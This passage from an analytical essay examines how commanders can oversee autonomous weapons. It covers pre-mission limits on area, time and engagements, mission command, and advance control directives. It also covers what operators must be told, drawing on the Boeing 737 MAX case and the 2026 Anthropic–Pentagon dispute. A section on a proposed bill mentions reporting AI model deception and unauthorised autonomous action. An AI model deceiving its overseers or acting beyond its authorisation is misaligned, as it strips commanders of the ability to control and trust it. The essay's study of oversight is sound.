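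Ramos nevertheless wants people to keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, with AI helping to point out contradictions. Ramos is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude or over the open ocean, where there is less clutter. The sky does have far fewer people and objects in it than a city street. That makes aircraft easy to detect but does not show whose they are, and the Tornado, the F/A-18 and the Iranian airliner were all in the sky when they were misidentified.

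A commander's most useful interventions, then, are those that take minutes. The commander can warn the pilot about an airliner before the escorts come within range, tell every flight with the same software to disarm after one strange turn, or bring the aircraft home. None of these would have stopped the missile in the twelfth second, but they might prevent a similar sequence of events from starting.

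### Supervision at machine speed

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that human supervision is nominal when machines act faster than people can think. This is plainly true of some weapons, such as a ship's defences against several missiles at once. Hawley, who is wary of automation, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too fast for people to take part in directly.

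The argument does not apply to every autonomous weapon. A drone that circles for half an hour before diving can give its supervisor ample time, if the radio link holds and the display shows what it is about to attack. Speed was also not the main problem for the crew who shot down the Tornado. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* identifies people's over-reliance on machines, rather than autonomy itself, as the greatest danger. That describes the Tornado case well but fits the F/A-18 case less well, because there the system fired by itself at a missile that did not exist, after an order that nobody intended as permission to fire.

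Defenders of fast weapons reply that people can supervise them through earlier decisions, such as when to switch on an automatic mode and what the computer should count as a threat. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) would start supervision even earlier, before the Pentagon awards a contract. It argues that opacity and brittleness are design problems that operators cannot solve, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. It therefore proposes that certification expose the design choices while the military and Congress can still review them.

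The reply is largely persuasive, but the Patriot accidents also show how earlier decisions go wrong. Somebody chose the broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles long before the Tornado took off, with plenty of time to think, and the choice was still a bad one for that night in Kuwait. People who decide early have more time than the operator but cannot see the aircraft, so they must imagine cases where their rule will fail. Their decisions count as supervision only if someone tests them against such cases and can change them when conditions change.

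Designers can also give the operator more time. In Hawley's view, the main problem with Patriot's automatic mode was that operators had few chances to influence an engagement already under way. The escort aircraft's software could instead show the pilot what it is about to do and wait 10 seconds before firing at anything that was not attacking. The pilot would then have 22 seconds, enough to deal with both aircraft in the 19-second case. An enemy fighter would also gain those 10 seconds, so the commander would have to decide before take-off which kinds of target justify the delay.

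## Setting limits before the mission

Besides requiring a delay before firing, a commander can set operating limits before take-off that restrict where, when, against which types of target and under what conditions a machine may use force. Good limits make safety rely less on a pilot noticing a strange turn within a few seconds.

American policy already assumes that commanders will set such limits. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to operate within the time and area that commanders intend. The original version mentioned only time, according to Scharre (2023) of the think tank CNAS. The 2023 revision also softened the requirement for testing and training, which once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

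Many of these limits reach the operator as rules of engagement. Cherry and Johnson's *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* calls these rules the commander's primary means of regulating force. They can restrict a weapon's targets, geographic range, time on station and use of munitions.

### Limits that work without an explanation

A commander who cannot find out why a machine acts as it does can still rely on a limit if something simpler than the machine's learned software enforces it. The clearest case is the number of engagements, since an aircraft carrying two missiles can fire at most twice, however many errors its software makes. A time limit is nearly as dependable, because a timer can lock the weapons at a set time whatever the aircraft is doing. Cherry and Johnson also mention energy supply, since a drone can operate only as long as its battery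 lasts.

An area limit needs more care. A short conventional program can compare the aircraft's position with a boundary and keep the weapons locked outside it, but an enemy may jam or falsify the satellite navigation signals that supply the position. A missile fired from just inside the boundary might also hit something 40 kilometres beyond it, so the commander has to limit the target's location as well as the aircraft's.

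A limit on the type of target is much weaker, because the opaque software has to apply it. An order to attack only bombers is no better than the software's ability to recognise them. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence. That confidence may be justified in ordinary light, but an enemy could produce the same report with cardboard cut-outs of wheels, and in fog the software may classify every vehicle as a truck. A commander who limits the type of target is relying on the software's test record.

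A rule that requires an aircraft to ask permission may be strong or weak depending on what triggers the request. "Ask before crossing the coast" depends on the aircraft's position, while "ask if the identification is doubtful" depends on software that may assign high confidence to a wrong identification and so never send the request.

The commander must also decide what the machine does when it loses its radio link. The simplest response is to lock the weapons and fly home, but then an enemy could stop any attack by jamming the link. A compromise is to let the weapon finish attacking a target that a person has already chosen. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets by hand, but the drones could adjust their flight paths even after losing the signal, according to Just Security. Under an earlier edition of the Department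 of Defense directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft that lost its link was not to engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect.

Limits on time and area reduce the risk of shooting down an airliner even if nobody knows how good the software is. Suppose airliners enter a block of sky at random, about six an hour, and the commander unlocks the weapons there for 20 minutes. On average two airliners will enter in that time, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. Cutting the window to 5 minutes lowers the average to 0.5 and the chance to 39%. If the commander also shrinks the block so that only a quarter of those airliners pass through it, the chance falls to about 12%. The risk of shooting down an airliner that enters during the window is then at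 most about 12%, even if the software mistakes every airliner for a bomber.

### Orders that state a purpose

Besides setting limits on what subordinates may do, armies have long told them what to achieve and let them work out how, an approach called mission command. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Prussian army of some 150 years ago, and NATO has since adopted it as its command philosophy. The commander states the purpose of the operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and expects subordinates to use their initiative when the plan no longer fits the situation. Devitt warns against relying on a detailed, phased plan instead, citing the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where such a plan nearly led the British to disaster.

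Hepworth and colleagues want officers to command machines in a similar way. As they interpret it, meaningful human control requires a person to oversee a system and be able to step in. This oversight depends on a radio link, which an enemy can attack, and it gives up much of the machine's speed. Under meaningful human command, the commander instead gives the machine an intent and limits, and the machine acts by itself within them. The commander keeps authority and responsibility, as with a human unit.

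Not all of the tradition transfers to machines. In a 2020 assessment, the analyst R. J. Bunker judged that machines can accept risk but cannot take part in mutual trust, and that shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and initiative transfer only in part. Hepworth and colleagues start from his assessment but conclude that the last four do transfer, with qualifications for shared understanding and initiative. They agree with Bunker about trust, because a commander can gain confidence in a machine but the machine does not trust the commander back.

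The group supports these changes with an invented story. A commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital and to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation. When its dust could reveal its position, the vehicle slows down, which adds 2–3% and is within its authority. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without a reply, and the commander approves after learning of it.

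That is a good result for an ambulance, but it would be a dangerous precedent for a weapon. The order did not cover a lost link, so the vehicle's built-in fail-safe relaxed one of the commander's limits. When force is involved, a machine that loses its link should have less authority than before, because a commander cannot call back a missile that has already hit the way they can approve a detour halfway through.

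Human subordinates also understand much that an order leaves unstated. A lieutenant ordered to keep a bridge clear for a convoy will not open fire on refugees crossing it. A machine has only the intent encoded in its design, training and instructions. Today's language models can often infer what a person giving an order would want, but a sensible answer from one before take-off does not prove that the software flying the aircraft will act on it. Wood gives the example of two dogs told to fetch. A hunting retriever bolts through whatever is in its way, while a guide dog first makes sure that its owner is safe. They behave differently because of training that the person giving the command may never have seen.

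A broad order also makes it hard to tell initiative from malfunction. If the commander in the escort example had ordered the aircraft to "protect the pilot", turning to face an unidentified contact might have been the right way to carry out the order. A human wingman could explain the turn afterwards, but nobody can get a reliable explanation from the uncrewed aircraft, so the commander might mistake a fault for good judgment.

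### Advance control directives

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, brought the phrase "meaningful human command" into this debate and uses it for a different proposal, the advance control directive. It is modeled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients record the treatments they would not want if they became unable to decide. A commander would record what an autonomous system may do when no human can follow events, such as when it is answering a cyberattack in milliseconds or has been under the sea for weeks.

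Before signing, the commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would slow down the cyber defence until people could follow each decision, and speed up the undersea patrol so that long uneventful stretches did not dull their attention. The document would describe:

- the machine and its vulnerabilities;
- the terrain and weather in which it has proved itself;
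- the missions it may carry out, and within what parameters;
- the legal obligations that apply;
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for which functions;
- safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records to keep.

The commander who signs would need to know the system intimately. More senior officers would need a summary of its main decision points, and the higher commander would accept ultimate responsibility for its use.

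The two versions of meaningful human command lead to nearly opposite ways of writing orders. Hepworth and colleagues avoid detailed instructions, while Devitt expects orders for machines to spell out many more options than orders for people. Looser orders are reasonable for choosing a route, but detailed orders are safer for choosing targets because nobody can count on an opaque system to fill the gaps as a person would.

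Medicine also gives reason for caution. Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives do not improve the outcomes that matter, partly because conditions near the end of life change too fast and in too many ways for patients to foresee. War is hardly easier to predict. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they are able to plan for, and that the machine will not change its mind or depart from what they have authorised. The first point is sound, but the second is in doubt when people do not fully understand the machine, as with the escort aircraft that broke formation for reasons nobody on the base can explain.

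### Relying on a handler's word

People know some things about a machine that they cannot put into a document. To use that knowledge, Wood proposes treating the operator as a handler, like the soldier who works with a military dog. Handlers would join while engineers were still training the AI, see the mistakes it made and try to trick it into making more. After each mission they would help the technicians find faults, and they would have a say in any retraining. In Wood's view, a force cannot buy an AI and immediately use it well, just as it cannot buy a trained dog and expect it to obey a stranger.

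This experience is supposed to give handlers reliable "gut feelings", which are useful when there is no time to study data. Officers would still give the orders, but the handler would judge in the field whether using the system was lawful, and would halt the strike if it was too dangerous.

The commander must then rely on a judgment that the handler may be unable to explain. Suppose the handler, a pilot, says before take-off that one of the escorts "feels wrong" today. The commander cannot inspect the feeling, but can check the pilot's record if someone has written down such misgivings before training flights and compared them with what happened. If the pilot had misgivings before 20 of 200 flights, and the aircraft misbehaved on 8 of those 20 (40%) and on 9 of the other 180 (5%), then misbehavior was eight times as common when the pilot expected it. The commander therefore has good reason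 to take the misgivings seriously, but should give less weight to the pilot's confidence, because 9 of the 17 flights on which the aircraft misbehaved came without warning.

A commander with such a record can reasonably accept the pilot's "no" without reasons, but should also want test results before relying on a "yes". Refusing can also be risky, since a fighter without its escorts may be in more danger. If the commander sends the aircraft anyway, that should be the commander's own decision, with the pilot's objection on record.

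The model suits a small team better than a large fleet. The US Air Force plans to have hundreds of uncrewed escorts, and a pilot may fly with whichever two are serviceable that day. Wood suggests pairing each handler with a particular AI program and loading it into the aircraft before the mission. This should also keep people from growing too attached to the hardware, as in Wood's example of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

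Familiarity can also produce false explanations. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its algorithm makes it favour a familiar beacon he carries. The soldiers conclude that the vehicle has bonded with him. A handler who believed this would predict the vehicle's movements correctly until the sergeant lent someone else the beacon.

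### A mission order for the escorts

In the escort example, the commander could state the mission's purpose and then set limits that do not depend on the aircraft's judgment. The statement of purpose might read: "Protect the crewed fighter on its patrol over the sea. Do not attack a civilian aircraft, even if the alternative is losing an escort."

| Limit | Order | Who may narrow it in flight | Who may widen it in flight |
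|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Weapons stay locked unless the escort and its target are both inside Block A | Pilot or commander | Commander, after checking civilian flights |
| Time | Weapons stay locked before 14:00 and after 14:40 | Pilot or commander | Commander, once, by up to 10 minutes |
| Targets | Only single contacts that the pilot has designated | Pilot or commander, by cancelling a designation | Nobody |
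| Engagements | One missile per designation, and two missiles on each escort | Pilot or commander | Commander, to allow a second missile at the same target |
| Permission | Escort asks the pilot before leaving formation; pilot asks the commander before designating a contact near an airway | Pilot or commander, by adding conditions | Commander |
| Lost link | Escort cancels its designations, locks its weapons and flies home | Not needed | Nobody |

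The pilot may narrow any limit without asking, because there may be only seconds to do it. The commander decides whether to widen a limit, since the commander can see the flight plans and is not flying an aircraft. If the pilot and commander lose contact, the original limits stand. Nobody may widen the target rule in flight, because an escort that chose its own targets would be an autonomous weapon, and the mission commander cannot grant the senior approval such a weapon would normally need. The lost-link rule is strict, but a commander who expects heavy jamming might relax it before take-off by letting an escort finish an attack on a target the pilot has already designated.

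To enforce the order, the aircraft needs a lock, separate from its learned software, that prevents each missile from launching until the pilot designates a target. Engineers can inspect and test such a lock with ordinary methods. If the escort had carried one, its strange turn would still have been a fault to investigate, but the pilot would have had good reason to believe that the turn could not lead to a launch, and the 11-second response would have mattered much less.

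### When the tank formation scatters

The escorts' order covers targets one at a time. Limits are harder to apply to a group of targets. In a case from Just Security, a drone swarm arrives 20 minutes after a tank formation is sighted, and the tanks have already scattered.

A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in the 20 minutes after a sighting, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Five minutes after the sighting, the circle would have been about 20 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, and a larger area will usually contain more farms and civilian vehicles, and perhaps some friendly tanks.

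Whether the approval still holds depends first on whether anyone kept track of the tanks. If a reconnaissance drone has followed every tank continuously, the swarm is still attacking the vehicles that the operator selected. If the tracks have been lost, the swarm must work out which tanks belonged to the formation, and may attack any tank it finds. According to Just Security, this would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even if the brigade had confined the swarm to a fixed area. That seems right, because the swarm would be selecting its own targets, and the approval for a semi-autonomous attack would therefore have lapsed.

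According to Cherry and Johnson, a commander's approval holds only if the attack remains proportionate up to the moment of the strike, and planners must revise their estimates of civilian harm when conditions change. If a tank moved from an open field to a spot beside a school, someone would have to decide again whether to attack it, even if the swarm had tracked it correctly.

That decision belongs to the brigade commander who approved the strike, or to an officer named in the order. American doctrine uses dynamic targeting for targets that planners did not schedule or expect. An operator with live pictures and delegated authority could select the scattered tanks one by one, and each selection would renew the approval for that tank alone. The operator could not tell the swarm to attack every tank in the area unless the Pentagon had already approved the swarm as an autonomous weapon for such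 missions. If the swarm cannot reach anyone, it should break off the attack, as the directive requires.

The brigade could have planned for this by writing an order that made the approval expire unless someone had confirmed the formation's position in the last five minutes. The swarm would then wait at a holding point until someone confirmed the position again. A timer can enforce that rule, so software doesn't have to judge what still counts as a formation. Some tanks would escape, and an enemy who learned of the rule would scatter on purpose. A commander who finds these drawbacks unacceptable can request a weapon approved to hunt single tanks, and the request would go to the officials with the authority to decide it.

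### Ignorance at an earlier moment

A critic could object that setting limits before the mission does not help anybody understand the machine. A commander who does not know why an aircraft turns at 14:20 was no better informed when signing the directive at 09:00, and the signature may only give that lack of understanding the appearance of official approval.

The objection is correct about limits that the opaque software has to apply. A commander who orders "attack only bombers" does not fully understand how the software identifies bombers, whether the order comes before the mission or during the fight. The objection is much weaker against limits on area, time and number. A commander can keep the software away from airliners, or give it only two missiles, without knowing why it might mistake an airliner for a bomber. The commander does need to know who else will be in the area. People can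 learn that from flight plans and reconnaissance before the mission, but hardly in the seconds before a launch.

The less anyone understands about how a machine identifies targets, the tighter the simple limits should be. Cherry and Johnson are confident that existing law and procedures can govern these weapons, but they also expect commanders to use them only in uncomplicated environments where civilian harm is a minor concern or precautions can deal with it. This restriction is severe, because a weapon that is acceptable only over an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes is no use to troops fighting in a town.

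Commanders will be tempted to widen the limits a little after each uneventful mission. Ten flights without a fault are weak evidence of reliability, even in the same conditions, because at 95% confidence they cannot rule out a failure rate as high as about 26%. They are even weaker evidence of reliability in different conditions, such as near an airport. A commander who wants to fly there should first have to produce test results from similar airspace.

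## What operators must be told about the machine

Test results from similar airspace help protect an airliner only if they reach the military pilot. In the American system, the manufacturer tells the military department what it knows, testers add their results, the department turns both into manuals and training, and the commander briefs the pilot. Anyone along the way can leave something out, and the pilot will usually have no way of noticing.

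### One page for the pilot

Suppose that in the escort example the commander had given the pilot a single page before take-off. It might have read as follows, with invented figures:

- Tested conditions: Both escorts carry version 4.2. It has flown 40 live sorties and 6,000 simulated ones, almost all over the sea and against one or two contacts. Nobody has tested it within 50 kilometres of an airway.
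- Known failures: On three live sorties an escort left formation to face an unidentified contact. Testers did not count these as failures because no missile launched.
- Changes: Version 4.2 replaced 4.1 on Tuesday. It prepares shots at 60 kilometres instead of 40.
- Lost link: After five seconds without a signal, an escort cancels its designations, locks its weapons and flies home.
- Unknown: Nobody knows what causes the turns, or whether both escorts might turn at once. If either turns without an order, tell both to hold fire.

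Reading this page beforehand would have saved the pilot time in the air. The average response took 11 seconds, 5 of which the pilot spent understanding what the aircraft was doing. If reading about the turns cut those 5 seconds to 2, the average response would fall to 8 seconds. If response times varied as much as before, the chance of taking longer than the 12 seconds available would fall from about 31% to about 2%.

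Each line should change something the pilot might do. Neither the number of settings in the neural network nor a general warning that AI can behave unexpectedly does this. The line about changes matters most to experienced pilots, because their habits come from the old version. The pilot learns from the line about the lost link that jamming will leave the fighter without escorts, which may affect how far the pilot flies into a jammed area.

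Operators must also be told what has not been tested, which is the easiest item to leave out. A blank space under "known failures" could mean that testers looked hard and found nothing, or that nobody looked. A pilot who reads that nobody has tested the aircraft near an airway can at least avoid airways.

### The duty to learn and to inform

Miller, a US Army lawyer, argues in *Command Responsibility* (2021) that the law already obliges commanders to find out how reliably an autonomous weapon identifies military targets and how often it mistakes civilian objects for them, and to pass that information on. Commanders have a duty to take necessary and reasonable measures to keep their forces within the law of war, and which measures are necessary depends on the weapon. Miller proposes to define meaningful human control as the control a commander needs in order to command responsibly.

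Commanders must seek out information that is reasonably available, and may not rely on assurances from superiors or subordinates that they should know are unreliable. They must also train the people who carry out their attacks. Miller concludes that weapons must be designed so that commanders can understand the weapons' capabilities and limitations and explain them to their forces.

Miller's example is a weapon that hunts tanks along a road. Some invented numbers show why its false alarm rate matters. Suppose the weapon recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. On a remote stretch with 20 tanks and 40 civilian vehicles, it would on average attack 19 tanks and 0.4 civilian vehicles. Near a town with 20 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it would on average attack 19 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, so more than half of its targets would be civilian. An operator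 told only that the weapon finds 95% of tanks would have no reason to keep it away from the town.

The argument describes good command persuasively, but it is less secure as a statement of existing law. Miller cites an article of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires commanders to make sure subordinates know their legal obligations. An operator could know those obligations without knowing anything about the software, so Miller must also assume that people cannot meet them without knowing the weapon's limits. That is plausible, but it is an interpretation. The United States also has not ratified the protocol, although it supports many of its provisions.

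The phrase "reasonably available" causes more trouble in practice, because a commander without clearance to read a test report can say that its contents were not available. The duty is therefore weakest where the information is secret, unless it also binds the people who hold the report. Miller extends the duty to higher ranks, since command responsibility applies at every level and a senior commander who gave subordinates a false impression of a weapon's reliability might face discipline.

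Miller accepts that a commander would not be liable for a truly unforeseeable act by a weapon, but thinks this excuse works only once, because the same act is foreseeable afterwards. With learned software, it may be hard to say what counts as the same act. If the warning after the escort's flight describes "a turn towards an unidentified contact", it covers many later cases, but if it describes "a turn towards a contact at 9,000 metres over the northern patrol area", almost every later fault will look new. Commanders at other bases may also not have heard about the warning.

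The last difficulty Miller raises is AI whose behaviour nobody can trace. Without "understandable AI", Miller writes, investigators could not find out why a weapon did something unforeseen, and commanders would have to severely restrict its use or stop using it. This is probably too pessimistic, because engineers can sometimes find a cause by replaying the recorded data, but it is a fairly good description of the commander's position in the escort example on the morning after the flight.

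### The Boeing 737 MAX

The most familiar case of a developer failing to tell operators about a machine is Boeing's 737 MAX, a civil airliner. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, and this tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

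In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who set pilots' training requirements did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds and allowed it to move the tail about four times as far. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials.

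On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 indicated that the nose was much too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

Boeing reasoned that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because they already had a checklist for when the tail moved without their command, whatever the cause. This reasoning had some support, since the evening before the crash another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric power that moved the tail, and landed safely. But Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. According to congressional investigators, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012.

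After the crash, Boeing and the regulator reminded pilots of the checklist. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 switched off the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that moves the tail. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS forced the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346. Boeing and the regulator had told pilots which switches to use but had not made clear that the wheel might be too stiff to turn at high speed. A briefing on an escort's abort command could have the same flaw if it did not mention that the command fails under jamming.

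In combat, as with the Boeing aircraft, the software can act on bad sensor data, the pilot has only seconds to respond, and the developer's safety case may rest on an optimistic guess about what the pilot can do in that time. Pilots of the Boeing aircraft also could not ask about a function they did not know existed, and neither would an escort pilot be able to if the aircraft had received an unannounced new mode.

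Boeing could have explained MCAS to pilots in a paragraph, because its engineers had written the rules, but it chose not to. Possibly nobody can explain a learned network that way, so its developer may only be able to describe how it has behaved in tests. Regulators could also ground the 737 MAX, which stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months while airlines flew other aircraft. An air force that grounds its escorts during a war may lose the pilots they protect. Finally, no enemy was trying to feed MCAS false readings, but an enemy air force could make great use of a document describing an escort's weaknesses.

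### Secrecy and confidence

The best argument for classifying such a document is that an enemy could use it. If testers have found that a certain radar decoy draws the escorts out of formation, an enemy who learned of it could build the decoy. One solution is to give pilots the instruction without the reason, for example "do not use the escorts within 80 kilometres of this coast". This protects the secret, but pilots won't know what to do if the decoys turn up somewhere else. The decoy would also endanger the pilots themselves, so it is usually better to clear them to read the finding and leave out how the testers obtained it.

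Manufacturers can reasonably protect their code and training data, because competitors could copy them and pilots would have no use for them. They have a much weaker claim to protect information about what the aircraft does when its sensors disagree, and a government can settle this in the contract before it buys anything. Manufacturers can also have a financial reason to tell pilots less. Boeing had a strong incentive to present the differences between the 737 MAX and the old model as small, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the new model required pilots to train in a simulator.

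Commanders may also keep quiet because they want pilots to trust the machine. A pilot who has just read about three unexplained turns might abort a justified attack. That risk is real, but the US Army's Patriot training shows the danger of keeping quiet, because crews learned to trust the system even though tests had revealed misclassifications. A pilot who trusts the machine only because nobody mentioned its problems will also lose that trust at the first strange turn, and then has reason to doubt everything else in the briefing.

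### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, publicly told the Pentagon that its product was not good enough for a particular military use. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to an internal platform called GenAI.mil and objected to terms that barred its use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). It grew worse after reports that the armed forces had used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using its model, and officials worried that the company might try to restrict them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

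Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had not taken up an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. In a clip that WBUR (2026) broadcast, he described a "basic unpredictability" in AI models that nobody had solved.

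Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied Anthropic's fears, saying the department had no interest in using AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. The department asked only to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes. SecurityWeek reported that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told an interviewer he needed a supplier "who's not going to wig out in the middle". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public and not to a company seeking profit.

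Anthropic received a letter on 4 March in which the department designated it a supply chain risk, according to Amodei (2026) in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. Courts have disagreed about whether the department could do this. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one on 25 September (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November,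 when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

Anthropic feared that the model would choose the wrong target, while the Pentagon feared that the model or its maker would refuse to help at a critical moment. Operators need to know about both possible failures. If a model will decline certain requests, the pilot's page should include this next to what the aircraft does when it loses its link.

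The Pentagon can reject a manufacturer's veto over a use and still want the manufacturer to warn it that the use is unsafe. Amodei's warning described the models of February 2026 and was too general for planning a mission, because it gave no error rates or conditions. But if the department penalises a supplier that combines a warning with a restriction, other suppliers may offer neither. The department could reduce that risk by requiring suppliers by contract to warn it of unsafe uses.

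### What developers would have to disclose

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed such a duty in June 2026. Her bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), would require companies that supply the most capable general-purpose AI models to report certain incidents to the Pentagon. They would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model or tampering with its training data, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior", which includes deception and unauthorised autonomous action that the company had not already disclosed.

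The Pentagon would pass these reports to the contracting officer, several headquarters offices, the National Security Agency's AI security centre and Cyber Command. It would also have to notify Congress within seven days. The bill does not require it to tell the units that use the model, though the defense secretary could add them to the list. Two congressional committees might therefore know about a fault while a pilot using the model does not.

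The reporting duty might not cover the escort aircraft. It applies to models that the defense secretary designates as significant for national security, and a program that only flies an aircraft in formation probably would not qualify. Another part of the bill would require the department to document an autonomous weapon's intended missions, known limitations, failure modes and assumptions before a senior official could approve it for operations. That is most of what belongs on the pilot's page. The people accountable for the weapon's use would have to receive enough training on the same subjects. The bill would also ban most autonomous weapons, with exceptions for defences against incoming attacks and for any system that Congress approved by name. It went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which assembled much of its own text on autonomous weapons from other bills.

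### Training and a common doctrine

Written warnings are of little use to a pilot who has never practised what they describe. Senator Kelly's bill in the U.S. Senate would therefore create separate training for operators, commanders and supervisors. They would have to train without satellite navigation and under jamming, and be certified in working with the machine as well as operating it. Operators would also be tested regularly on identifying targets manually, so they could continue if the system failed.

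The bill also calls for "continuous retraining tied to software updates", which would help pilots whose experience is with an older version, but it doesn't specify which updates require retraining. If the manufacturer updated the escorts every two weeks and each update required four hours of training, every pilot would spend 104 hours a year retraining, or 13 eight-hour days. An air force would have to reserve the simulator for updates that change how the escorts behave around weapons and other aircraft, and send pilots a short notice about the rest. Someone would then have to judge which changes are minor, and with learned software that judgment can be wrong.

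Each service can now write its own manuals and training for these machines. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command might unify these. Vincent reports that, under the memo of 30 November, planners were to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have an initial form of the command working by 1 October 2027. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

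Oliverio reported that Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". US Special Operations Command has powers of this kind and uses them to develop doctrine and training for its forces. A similar command for autonomous weapons could require a standard briefing for every uncrewed aircraft and drone, so that an army unit would hear about a fault the air force had found in shared software. But the mission in the memo is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly, and it includes nothing about telling operators the weapons' limits. The command also needs new legislation, although according to the memo the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

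### Refusing an unexplained machine

Suppose the commander orders the pilot to fly with the same escorts the next morning and cannot say why one of them turned. A soldier must refuse an order to shoot prisoners because the act is plainly a crime, and no explanation from the commander could change that. The pilot, by contrast, only suspects that the flight might end in an unlawful attack, and the right information could settle the matter. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, so a pilot who refuses risks a court martial. Not having been told how the software works would be a weak defence, because pilots use a lot of equipment without understanding it.

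Pilots already check an ordinary aircraft's maintenance records before a flight and can turn it down if it has a dangerous fault, without accusing anyone of ordering a crime. An air force could treat a missing briefing the same way, so that nobody flies with new software until someone has explained what changed. A commander whose base was under attack might have to override the rule, but could record the decision under their own name and set tighter limits on the escorts' weapons.

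Neither U.S. Senate bill goes this far. Kelly's bill would protect operators from reprisals for reporting concerns about a weapon's reliability, but would not let them refuse to use it. Gillibrand's would give the accountable decision-maker the "authority and practical ability" to pause or deactivate a system, but that person might be the commander rather than the operator.

A lack of explanation can sometimes become a reason to think an order unlawful. If the pilot knows that the software often mistakes low-flying airliners for bombers, and the commander orders the escorts to choose their own targets beside an airport, the pilot has good grounds to believe the attack would be indiscriminate and should refuse. The pilot has those grounds only because someone disclosed the fault. A commander who mainly wants obedience therefore has a motive to say less, and this is a good reason to have the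 testers write the page.

In the escort example, the pilot should first ask whether the missile could have launched without a designation. If engineers can show by morning that a separate lock would have prevented a launch, the pilot has little reason to refuse, even though nobody has explained the turn. If nobody knows whether the missile could have launched, the pilot can offer to fly with the escorts unarmed.

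## What operators must report to their commanders

A pilot who offers to fly with the escorts unarmed has at least told the commander about the strange turn. In the escort example, this happened easily because the two reviewed the flight together. A pilot who stopped the turn without much trouble and landed late might have said nothing about it without breaking any rule.

### Duties that already exist

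Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make their commanders prevent and suppress breaches of the Geneva Conventions by people under their control, and report them to the competent authorities. The duty falls on commanders, so an operator's duty to report has to come from national orders. The article also concerns breaches by people, so a machine's wrong turn does not count as one.

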